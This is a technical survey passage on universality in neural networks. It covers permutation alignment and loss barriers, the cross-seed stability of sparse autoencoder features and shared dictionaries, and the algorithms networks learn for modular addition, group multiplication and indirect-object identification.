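Experiments with permutations usually need very wide networks. The standard explanation is that more neurons allow more orderings, so a good one is more likely to exist. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that sufficiently wide image classifiers connect without any alignment. Averaging pairs of ResNet-20 networks at 32 times the usual width lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 2.7 percentage points, compared with 5.1 points with weight matching. Even random permutations left the accuracy of wide networks high.

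Their explanation is that each wide network uses only a small fraction of its neurons, and two networks mostly use different ones. Each network's weights also give almost no response to the other's activations. The averaged network then runs both computations side by side, and the output of layer $\ell$ at the midpoint is approximately

$$f_\ell\left(\tfrac12(\theta_A+\theta_B)\right) \approx \frac{f_\ell(\theta_A) + f_\ell(\theta_B)}{2^\ell}.$$

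The averaged network's final scores are a scaled-down sum of the two original networks' scores, so it predicts the same classes as an ensemble of both. The smaller scores make its predictions too uncertain, and the loss barrier approaches zero only after rescaling. This result also depends on strong weight decay, which concentrates activity in few neurons. When Ito and colleagues weakened the weight decay, large barriers returned.

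A near-zero barrier between such networks is not evidence that their neurons match, because it depends on active neurons being paired with inactive ones. Ordinary transformers have large barriers before alignment, so they do not connect this way by themselves. A learned rotation could in principle produce a similar arrangement by turning the two models' activity into separate directions. This is unlikely for the small vision transformers, where most of the reduction in the barrier came from weight matching, which brings similar weights together. It remains possible for the billion-parameter models. One could check by measuring whether the learned alignment makes corresponding weights more or less similar.

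### Working averages and matching parts

Two well-aligned networks can have a low loss barrier between them even if some of their neurons don't match. Suppose the alignment pairs a French neuron in one network with a comma neuron in the other. On French text, the averaged neuron is about half as active as the French neuron was, and its output weights are the average of the two neurons' output weights. It therefore writes the French neuron's output at about a quarter of its original strength, along with an equal amount of the comma neuron's output. If the second network has its own French neuron, averaging that neuron with its match contributes another quarter. The French signal becomes weaker and noisier, but later layers may tolerate this, especially after normalisation.

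Results for Pythia-160M suggest that the barrier between two networks can be low even when few of their neurons match. Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1.26 per cent of the model's neurons have a close counterpart across seeds, yet the barrier for a pair of models of this size falls to 0.18. The two results come from different pairs, and some neurons may match too weakly to pass the study's strict threshold. Still, the low barrier does not establish that most neurons match.

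*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* also tried soft permutations, which replace each neuron with a weighted mixture of several. Relaxing one-to-one matching in this way often improved the averaged model, although the aligned endpoint no longer computed exactly the original function.

One can test whether particular parts match by changing their pairing and seeing whether the barrier rises. Tran, Bui and colleagues did this for a layer with four heads, which has 24 possible orderings. They chose an ordering by comparing the heads' query-key and value-output maps, then measured the barrier for all 24. On average, their choice ranked between second and fifth, with a barrier close to the lowest. Poorly matched orderings gave higher barriers, so these heads are not interchangeable. But the two versions of the layer had to work with the same frozen layers, which probably made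 their heads more alike than those of fully independent models.

### What a remaining barrier means

A barrier that remains after alignment may reflect a real difference between the networks, such as different features or algorithms, or it may mean that the search missed a better alignment. For Pythia-160M, learning changes of coordinates for both models instead of one lowered the barrier from 0.27 to 0.18, even though both methods can reach the same set of relative alignments. Part of the 0.27 barrier therefore came from the difficulty of the optimisation. Tran, Bui and colleagues point out that there is generally no way to certify that an alignment is the best possible, so a measured barrier is only an upper limit on the lowest one achievable.

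The alignment may also fail to account for features that move between layers, which Ainsworth and colleagues note can happen. In that case, averaging layer by layer combines unrelated computations, even if both networks contain the same detector.

The OLMo result could have any of these causes. Its barrier of 1.53 is more than eight times that of the similarly sized Pythia pair, which might mean that the two OLMo models have less in common. But OLMo also has a different architecture, and the researchers used a lower learning rate to align it. They suggest that training data, initialisation and optimisation may all contribute, but we can't separate their effects from the barrier alone.

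## Features: directions singled out by sparsity and data

Weight alignment matches neurons and heads but not features, since any direction in the residual stream could represent a feature. A direction can still be distinguished from the others if each text activates only a few features.

### How sparse features become visible

Suppose a layer's activation is $h = x_1d_1 + x_2d_2$ and each feature is active on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the other. Then 97 per cent of the nonzero activations contain a single feature, so each of these lies on one of two lines, along $d_1$ or $d_2$. Anyone who plotted the activations could read off these two directions, whatever axes the plot used.

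Now suppose that both coefficients are always active and are independent standard normal variables. The activations are $h = Dx$, where the columns of $D$ are the two directions, and they form a smooth elliptical cloud. For any rotation $R$, $DRx$ has the same distribution as $Dx$, so no amount of data could distinguish the columns of $D$ from those of $DR$, an ambiguity that sparsity removes.

The architecture privileges a layer's neuron axes, which are known before training and number one per neuron. Sparse features depend instead on what the model learned and on the texts used to look for them. They can outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream and need not be perpendicular.

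### What a sparsity penalty rules out

An SAE's encoder turns each activation into a list of coefficients, called a code, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = Dz + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $D$ is one dictionary direction, and each entry of $z$ is the activity of one latent, the SAE's counterpart of a neuron. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$. Some designs add an L1 penalty proportional to $\sum_i |z_i|$. The TopK design instead keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the others to zero.

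Reconstruction alone does not determine the dictionary, because replacing $z$ by $Mz$ and $D$ by $DM^{-1}$ leaves $\hat h$ unchanged for any invertible matrix $M$. But mixing latents usually changes the penalty. For example, rotating the code $(1, 0)$ by 45° gives $(0.71, 0.71)$ and raises the penalty from 1 to 1.41.

Simple codes show which matrices leave the L1 penalty unchanged for every $z$. A code with a single 1 in position $i$ turns into column $i$ of $M$, so the absolute values in each column must sum to 1. A code with 1s in positions $i$ and $j$ turns into the sum of two columns, whose absolute values must sum to 2. That is possible only if the two columns never have opposite signs in the same row. Changing the second 1 to −1 shows that they never have the same sign in a row either. No row can therefore have two nonzero entries, and $M$ can only reorder the latents and flip their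 signs. Most SAEs also require the coefficients to be non-negative, which leaves only reordering. (Training usually fixes each direction's length at one, since otherwise the SAE could evade the penalty by shrinking the codes and lengthening the directions.)

Yao and colleagues point out that an SAE's encoder and decoder can absorb any invertible change of the stream's coordinates without changing the codes, although only rotations also preserve the reconstruction error. So if two models differ by a rotation, matching latents are active on the same texts even though their directions differ.

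### When a sparse description is unique

Ruling out free mixing does not guarantee a unique answer. Suppose a dictionary contains two perpendicular directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, and also $d_3 = (d_1+d_2)/\sqrt2$. The activation $d_1 + d_2$ can then be coded as either $(1, 1, 0)$ or $(0, 0, \sqrt2)$. A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ can use either code. An L1 penalty favours the second, whose coefficients sum to 1.41 instead of 2. This may be one reason SAEs with an L1 penalty agree better across seeds than TopK SAEs do.

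The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. The classical condition for uniqueness is a spark greater than $2k$, where $k$ is the maximum number of active latents in a code. If two different codes gave the same activation, their difference would be a combination of at most $2k$ directions that sums to zero, which is impossible with a spark that large. In the example the spark is 3, which is too small for $k = 2$. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a proof that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and no reconstruction error meets the condition, so its features are unique up to order and scale, though real SAEs always leave some error.

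Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, require two training runs to agree on both the dictionary and the codes, up to order and sign. They prove that the first kind of agreement does not imply the second, because for some dictionaries there is always another encoder that reconstructs equally well with different active latents. Codes become nearly unique if the dictionary roughly preserves their length,

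$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2,$$

for every $z$ that uses only latents active on one or other of two observed inputs. Features that occur together must also be active separately on some inputs, since nothing in the data could otherwise tell them apart. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly finds that SAEs can fully recover features that are extremely sparse and do not overlap, but only partly recover less sparse ones.

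### Two SAEs trained on one model

SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model share its coordinates, so researchers can compare their directions without alignment. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of two SAEs one to one. They called a latent shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. On an MLP of Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30 per cent of them. On Pythia-160M, SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42 per cent. When they compared nine seeds, about 35 per cent of latents still appeared in only one.

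Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its partner in the other SAE was active on fragments of words, and the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A single SAE therefore misses some features that a researcher would consider meaningful.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. The closest of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.16 with a given feature.

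The paper calls a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. In its two tallies, 45 and 52 per cent of features are stable, and 8 and 10 per cent are unstable. The rest, about 40 per cent or more, reappear in some runs but not others.

Other studies report figures between and above these. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a consistency of 0.80 for well-chosen TopK SAEs, but this is an average similarity between paired features, not a share of features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares three dictionary sizes, and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained an SAE with only 15 latents. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M and counted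 features that had a match in both of the others.

| Study | Latents | Features matched |
|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason* | 15 | 93% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 92% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87% |
| Lim and colleagues | 8,192 | 64% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 | 75% on average |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 55% |
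| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |

Larger dictionaries generally agree less, but the rows also differ in model, layer, sparsity and matching rule. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied only the dictionary size, the effect depended on the layer. Increasing the size from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share from 22 to 9 per cent in layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6 to 47 per cent in layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

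Allowing too many active latents can also greatly reduce agreement. In the Pythia-70M experiments, 64 per cent of features were stable with $k = 64$ and 3 per cent with $k = 256$, where most latents were hardly ever active. All three main studies used the same training data order for every seed, which, as Lim and colleagues note, probably makes matches easier to find.

A cosine of 0.7 still leaves an angle of 45°, so a match might be a neighbouring feature rather than the same one. To check, Lim and colleagues compared the features' activity on the same tokens. Stable features had a median correlation of 0.90 with their best match and at most 0.03 with their second-best. When they randomly rotated one of the dictionaries, no pair reached a cosine of 0.7. The matches therefore reflect real agreement between the SAEs.

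### What the unstable features do

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much stable and unstable features contribute by setting each group to zero. Unstable features are active on fewer tokens (0.18 per cent, against 0.44 per cent for stable ones), so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction, and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activations. Stable features therefore account for most of what an SAE captures, even though many of its features do not recur.

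Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Automatically generated descriptions of unstable features often mention spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", while those of stable features more often mention phrases or grammatical roles, such as "no longer" or reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" appears in 39 per cent of descriptions for unstable features and 11 per cent for stable ones.

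Although unstable features seldom recur individually, they occupy a smaller part of the stream. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this with the effective rank. Let $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ be the singular values of a table of feature directions, and let $p_i$ be each one's share of their sum. The effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),$$

which equals $n$ if $n$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero. For equally large sets of features, it was 0.59 to 0.65 of the full 768 dimensions for unstable features and 0.80 to 0.81 for stable ones.

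The researchers then took the $r$ main directions of one SAE's unstable features and measured how much of another SAE's unstable features lay within their span. The span captured nearly as much of the second SAE's unstable features as of the first's, which suggests that different seeds divide up the same region in different ways. Some of this overlap is trivial when $r$ is large, because a random subspace would also capture a share of about $r/768$. A linear classifier that recognised unstable features by their directions alone gave better evidence that the region is specific to them. It worked almost as well on other seeds as on the one used to train it.

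Gerasimov and colleagues showed how such a region could arise in a synthetic experiment. They made 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 80 with generic directions and 20 confined to one plane, and generated each activation by adding eight of them. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs found similar subspaces for them. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the condition for unique codes fails there.

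However, different choices of axes within the plane can't fully explain the low reappearance rate. Every direction in a plane lies within 45° of one of four evenly spaced directions, which gives a cosine of at least 0.71 and counts as a match. The SAEs must therefore have used very few latents for the plane, bunched them together or mixed in directions from outside it.

The results of Lim and colleagues also complicate the explanation, because features in crowded regions tended to recur more than isolated ones. They had expected the reverse, since a crowded region should leave more freedom to choose axes. The best single predictor of a feature's stability was its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one had the higher value 82 per cent of the time. One explanation they offer is that crowded regions represent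 important concepts, for which every SAE learns many latents, while isolated features are often accidents of initialisation.

### Features in separately trained models

SAEs trained on different models may differ because the models learned different features, or because the SAEs described the same features differently. Their directions also cannot be compared directly. In McCann's test with Pythia-70M, an SAE from one copy worked on another only after a rotation had aligned them, and models of different widths have vectors with different numbers of components.

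Comparing when and how strongly each latent fires on the same tokens avoids the problem. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) did this for Pythia-160M and a Mamba model of similar size, which has no attention heads. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on every layer of each model. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens.

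| What changed | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the SAE's seed | 0.81 |
| The Pythia model's seed | 0.76 |
| The architecture, from Pythia to Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation appears even when the model stays the same. Changing the model's seed lowers the correlation by only another 0.05, so the SAEs seem to be a larger source of disagreement than the models. However, Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidate features to search, which raises its best correlations somewhat. The comparison also doesn't show how well the best of several hundred thousand unrelated, rarely active features would correlate by chance.

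The best matches were mostly simple features, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark. Features for more abstract themes typically correlated at 0.3 to 0.8, because two latents can respond to the same theme but most strongly to different examples. Features with very low correlations were mostly uninterpretable. Matches tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a feature in Pythia's layer 4 usually matched one around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

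Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired features across models by their firing patterns and then compared the geometry of their directions. They used SVCCA and representational similarity analysis, two measures that a rotation leaves unchanged. Representational similarity analysis correlates the distances between all pairs of features in one model with the corresponding distances in the other.

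For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, SVCCA gave 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings. The correlation of distances was only 0.195, against 0.0004. Both scores would be 1 if one set of directions were a rotated copy of the other, so the features have related but far from identical arrangements. These scores cover only the pairs that Lan and colleagues kept, typically about 20 per cent, after discarding those that shared a partner, responded to punctuation or had no strongly activating word in common.

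### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can train one dictionary shared across models instead of matching separate ones. Crosscoders and universal SAEs both do this by aligning firing patterns rather than directions. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes a crosscoder that gives each model its own encoder and decoder but uses one list of latents for all of them. Each latent has a separate direction in each model, so the models' coordinates do not need to agree. A latent counts as shared if its directions in the different models have similar lengths, and as specific to one model if only that model's direction is long. Universal SAEs also give each model its own directions, but one randomly chosen model computes the code for each batch of text, and all the models reconstruct their activations from that code.

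Training a shared dictionary on two models encourages the same agreement that the dictionary is used to measure. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) discusses this bias towards shared features in the standard crosscoder. One remedy is to reserve some latents for shared content and force their directions to be identical in both models, which leaves the other latents free to specialise. Identical directions make sense only for models with common coordinates, such as a model and its fine-tuned version.

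*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary of 32,768 latents for four base models, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, with one to two billion parameters each. The shared dictionary explained 97 per cent as much variance as a separate SAE for each model. Its latents' activity correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as the activity of latents from separate SAEs that were matched after training. When 128 latents were selected for a token separately in each model, about 59 were the same in all four.

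Two checks suggest that the training objective did not create all of this agreement. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing the term that rewards reconstructing one model from another's code lowered the typical correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. That is still high, but the models continued to share their choice of latents during training. In the second check, the researchers froze a dictionary built from three models and fitted an encoder and decoder for the fourth. The fitted encoder and decoder explained, on average, 98 per cent as much variance as the fourth model's own SAE.

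The existence of a shared dictionary does not mean it is the only possible one. Ognev and colleagues trained theirs from three seeds and found almost the same explained variance each time, but different sets of features can give equally good reconstructions. Matching latents also don't always have matching effects. Scores for how a latent relates to the input and to the output correlated between models at only about 0.5.

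### Features with more than one dimension

Some features need more than one direction. Yao and colleagues discuss work by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models represent days of the week and months as circles, and that no single direction is enough for the computations that use them. The natural unit for comparing such features is then a plane. Lan and colleagues cite findings that month features are arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, so the shape can recur even if the directions an SAE uses to describe it do not.

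An SAE has to cover a circle with several latents, each active on one arc. If activations are spread evenly around the circle, rotating all the latents by the same angle gives an equally good description, so sparsity can't determine the angle. If the activations form separate clusters, such as one for each month, the clusters can fix the directions.

The usual matching rule would often miss this kind of disagreement. Suppose one SAE covers a circle with eight evenly spaced latents and another uses the same arrangement rotated by half a step. Every latent then has a partner 22.5° away, with a cosine similarity of 0.92, so the two dictionaries appear to agree completely. The gaps are larger in three or more dimensions. A direction midway between three perpendicular axes has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each, so the same freedom to rotate the latents would appear as instability.

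### Missing features or poor methods

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful division of activation space, not a list of the features the model truly uses. On a strong version of this view, models have no discrete features to find, and each SAE imposes its own categories. SAEs with larger dictionaries agree less, and some interpretable features appear in only one SAE, which both support this. More training doesn't remove the disagreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 per cent.

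The strong version does not easily explain the stable features. About half of the features in layer 7 of GPT-2 reappear in nearly every run, which would be unlikely if the SAEs were dividing a continuous space arbitrarily. Stability also depends on what the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though automatic descriptions of the features could still score well.

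The alternative is that the features exist but current SAEs fail to identify them. The synthetic experiment proves that this can happen, because all 100 features were real and the SAEs missed those in the plane. The design of the SAE also matters in GPT-2. The table compares designs that reconstruct about equally well. (JumpReLU is a variant in which each latent has its own learned threshold.)

| Design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
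|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |

With the same model, number of latents and explained variance, JumpReLU has a third as many unstable features as TopK, so much of the instability must come from the method. Nelson and colleagues also report that modest changes to the TopK design improved both stability and reconstruction.

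Greater stability does not prove that a method has found the model's own features, because a method can make the same mistake every time. An SAE that always merged "French" and "Paris" into one latent would look perfectly stable. A harder test would be whether L1, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs find the same stable features, and whether changing those features has the same effect on the predictions of separately trained models.

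## Algorithms: recurrence without matching parts

Two networks may reach their answers by the same steps even if they have no neuron, head or SAE feature in common. Gurnee and colleagues call this algorithmic universality. Testing for it requires a way to compare the steps without matching the parts that carry them out.

### What it takes to run the same algorithm

An algorithm consists of intermediate variables and a rule for computing each one from earlier ones. To claim that a network runs an algorithm, a researcher must specify which activations hold each variable. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this assignment a mapping, and call it consistent if

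$$\tau_j\big(N(h)\big) = F_j\big(\tau(h)\big).$$

Here $h$ contains the activations that hold the earlier variables, $\tau(h)$ gives the values of those variables, and $F_j$ is the algorithm's rule for variable $j$. The network next computes the activations $N(h)$, from which $\tau_j$ gives the value of variable $j$. Applying $F_j$ to $\tau(h)$ must give the same value as applying $\tau_j$ to $N(h)$.

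Activations can correlate with a variable that the network never uses, so researchers also intervene. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher hypothesizes that it first computes $s = a + b$ and then adds $c$. The researcher runs it on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activations that supposedly hold $s$ with those from a run on (4, 5, 7). If the hypothesis is right, the network should output $9 + 3 = 12$. If the replaced activations held $b + c$ instead, the output would be $1 + 12 = 13$. The share of swaps that give the predicted result is called interchange intervention accuracy.

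A claim of this kind remains true under every function symmetry if the researcher allows enough mappings. If a symmetry turns $h$ into $Ah$, applying $A^{-1}$ before the old mapping recovers the same values, and the swaps have the same effects. Because one can rotate the residual stream, the allowed mappings there must include arbitrary directions and subspaces.

The mapping can also be completely different in each network. Two networks could run the same algorithm even if one held $s$ in three neurons of layer 2 and the other held it in forty neurons of layer 5.

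Symmetry does not guarantee that different seeds lead to the same algorithm. Networks that add the numbers in different orders give the same output for every input, but no change of coordinates turns the 12 in the swap test into a 13. Whether seeds lead to the same algorithm is therefore an empirical question, which researchers have studied in most detail for modular addition.

### Clocks and pizzas

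The task is to find the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by a fixed number $p$, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 gives 1. The trigonometric method places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and the whole number $k$ is called the frequency. Nanda and colleagues found this method in small transformers. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to complete the method.

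The clock adds the two angles, using identities such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb).$$

It then gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is correct. With $p = 59$ and one frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.994 against 1 for the right one. Networks therefore add up scores from several frequencies, each of which gives near-maximal scores to different wrong answers.

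The clock has to multiply the two inputs, which attention can do. The pizza only averages the two points on the circle, giving

$$\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The network finds the right line by taking absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs, and its scores are approximately

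$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is close to zero for points on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Using several frequencies helps here too, because points opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the two methods apart. Their "distance irrelevance" is the average spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same $a-b$, divided by its spread over all pairs. It is low if the score depends mainly on $a-b$, as in the pizza algorithm. "Gradient symmetricity" measures whether small changes to the two input vectors affect the scores in the same way. They should in the pizza algorithm, which uses only the average of the input vectors. The table compares two trained networks.

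| Measurement | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues' description | Pizza | Clock |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Accuracy using only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Distance irrelevance depends only on the output scores, so every function symmetry preserves it. The two networks therefore compute different functions, and no function symmetry connects them, even though both give the right answer for every pair.

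To see what determines the method a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained networks whose attention was a mixture of constant and learned weights. As the share of learned attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza method to the clock method, and wider networks switched at a higher share. These results leave out most of the networks they trained, because only 34 per cent of one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 per cent of deeper ones passed their strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and how those networks add is largely unexplained.

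### One description for both

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock does not occur in practice. They model the input to each first-layer neuron as $\cos(wa + \phi) + \cos(wb + \phi')$, where the phases $\phi$ and $\phi'$ belong to the neuron. If the two phases are equal, this becomes

$$(\cos wa + \cos wb)\cos\phi - (\sin wa + \sin wb)\sin\phi,$$

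which depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle. All neurons with the same frequency then receive information from a two-dimensional disc, as in the pizza. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons receive the two points separately, which takes four dimensions.

In hundreds of trained networks, the phases were nearly always close to equal, with both constant and learned attention. In a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock, two directions explained over 99 per cent of the variation in the inputs to a group of neurons. This is good evidence against the clock interpretation, because if attention had already added the angles, the neurons' inputs should reflect it. But the result concerns only the first step, and the two published networks still differ in how much their final scores depend on $a-b$.

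McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a broader description that would cover both methods. It generalises the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number modulo 91 from its remainders modulo 7 and 13. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder limits the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number belongs to both cosets.

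A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way. McCracken and colleagues suggest that each frequency instead limits the answer to an approximate coset, a set of numbers close together on that frequency's circle. Combining several frequencies leaves one answer. They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of $p$. For $p = 59$, their formula implies that five random frequencies give at least a 90 per cent chance that every wrong answer scores at least a tenth below the right one. Earlier studies found between three and eight frequencies in trained networks.

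They also replaced neurons' inputs with fitted sine waves in networks of one to four layers, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent over a wide range of training settings. In transformers, the later layers needed terms in $a+b$ as well as separate terms in $a$ and $b$. Networks that fit the shared description can therefore still differ in how they do the calculation.

### Which frequencies a network learns

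Networks trained from different seeds learn different frequencies. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, prove for two-layer networks that frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the neuron's starting weights determine which one dominates. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends this account to related tasks. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that the neuron in a single-neuron network may not settle on one frequency.

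The symmetry argument explains why no frequency recurs more than another when $p$ is prime. With $p = 59$, multiplying every number by 2 modulo 59 keeps all the sums correct, because $a + b = c$ implies $2a + 2b = 2c$. This only relabels the inputs and outputs, and random starting weights are equally likely under any labelling. The relabelling turns frequency $k$ into frequency $2k$, and other multipliers turn $k into each of the remaining frequencies. All 29 distinct frequencies must therefore be equally likely, provided that training uses every pair or draws a fresh random sample for each run. Two runs that each learn five frequencies should have an average of $25/29$, or about 0.9, of a frequency in common.

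This relabelling is a symmetry of the task, and it generally changes the function a network computes. When the modulus is not prime, relabelling cannot turn every frequency into every other, so networks can be more likely to learn some frequencies than others. McCracken and colleagues found that networks adding modulo 66 tend to use frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

### Combining permutations

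*A Toy Model of Universality* extends the trigonometric method to other groups, which are sets of operations that one can combine and undo. One example is the group of 120 ways to reorder five objects. The task is to predict the single reordering $ab$ that has the same effect as doing $b$ and then $a$.

A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each operation so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. In the proposed algorithm, the network turns both inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and gives each candidate $c$ the score

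$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big).$$

When $c = ab$, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of the plane and the score is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, as in the clock.

Each group has a limited list of basic representations, which take the place of frequencies. The paper reports evidence of this algorithm in every network it examined, across two architectures and seven groups. In the main network, trained on reorderings of five objects, removing the part of the neurons' activity that encoded $\rho(ab)$ for one representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

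However, both the number and the choice of representations varied between seeds. Over 50 seeds on this task, networks most often learned a one-dimensional and a four-dimensional representation. They learned a second four-dimensional one less often and never learned the six-dimensional one. The paper concludes that networks share a family of solutions, but which of these a network learns is somewhat arbitrary. Symmetry does not require the representations to be equally likely here, since relabelling operations cannot change the dimension of a representation.

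*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) studied the same task and architecture and concluded that networks use cosets instead. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both descriptions were correct about individual neurons but left out how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices permute a small set of learned vectors, and the network needs a neuron for each pair of vectors. This explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation more often than the other. The more common one needs at least 5 vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the other needs at least 10 vectors, and so 100 neurons.

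Wu and colleagues tested their account by using it to write a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. If the account is right, the program can use the network's structure to avoid trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks and took about a third as long as trying every input. It gave no guarantee for about half of the networks, and many of those deviated from the account. A similar program based on cosets gave no guarantee for any network.

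All the networks they examined fitted both of the older descriptions, so whether the same algorithm recurred in all of them or only about half depends on how detailed the description is. They also repeated the interventions that had supported the coset account on a network for which it could not be right, and the results again favoured it. Passing such a test may therefore be only weak evidence that a network uses a particular algorithm.

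### Language models of different sizes

No change of coordinates maps a 768-dimensional residual stream onto a 2,560-dimensional one, and larger models have more heads and neurons. The parts of a small model and a large one therefore cannot be paired one to one, but their algorithms can still be compared. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compares them using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

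The algorithm described here has three steps and is based on earlier work on GPT-2 small. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Other heads use this information to direct attention away from "John". In the last step, name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated one.

The heads that carry out these steps changed during training. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped being one after 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model continued to do the task. To check whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues disrupted the heads responsible for each step and divided the effect on the answer by the effect of disrupting everything that could feed into the same point. This ratio was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step.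 It did not shift dramatically as heads changed roles, and it was also high in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

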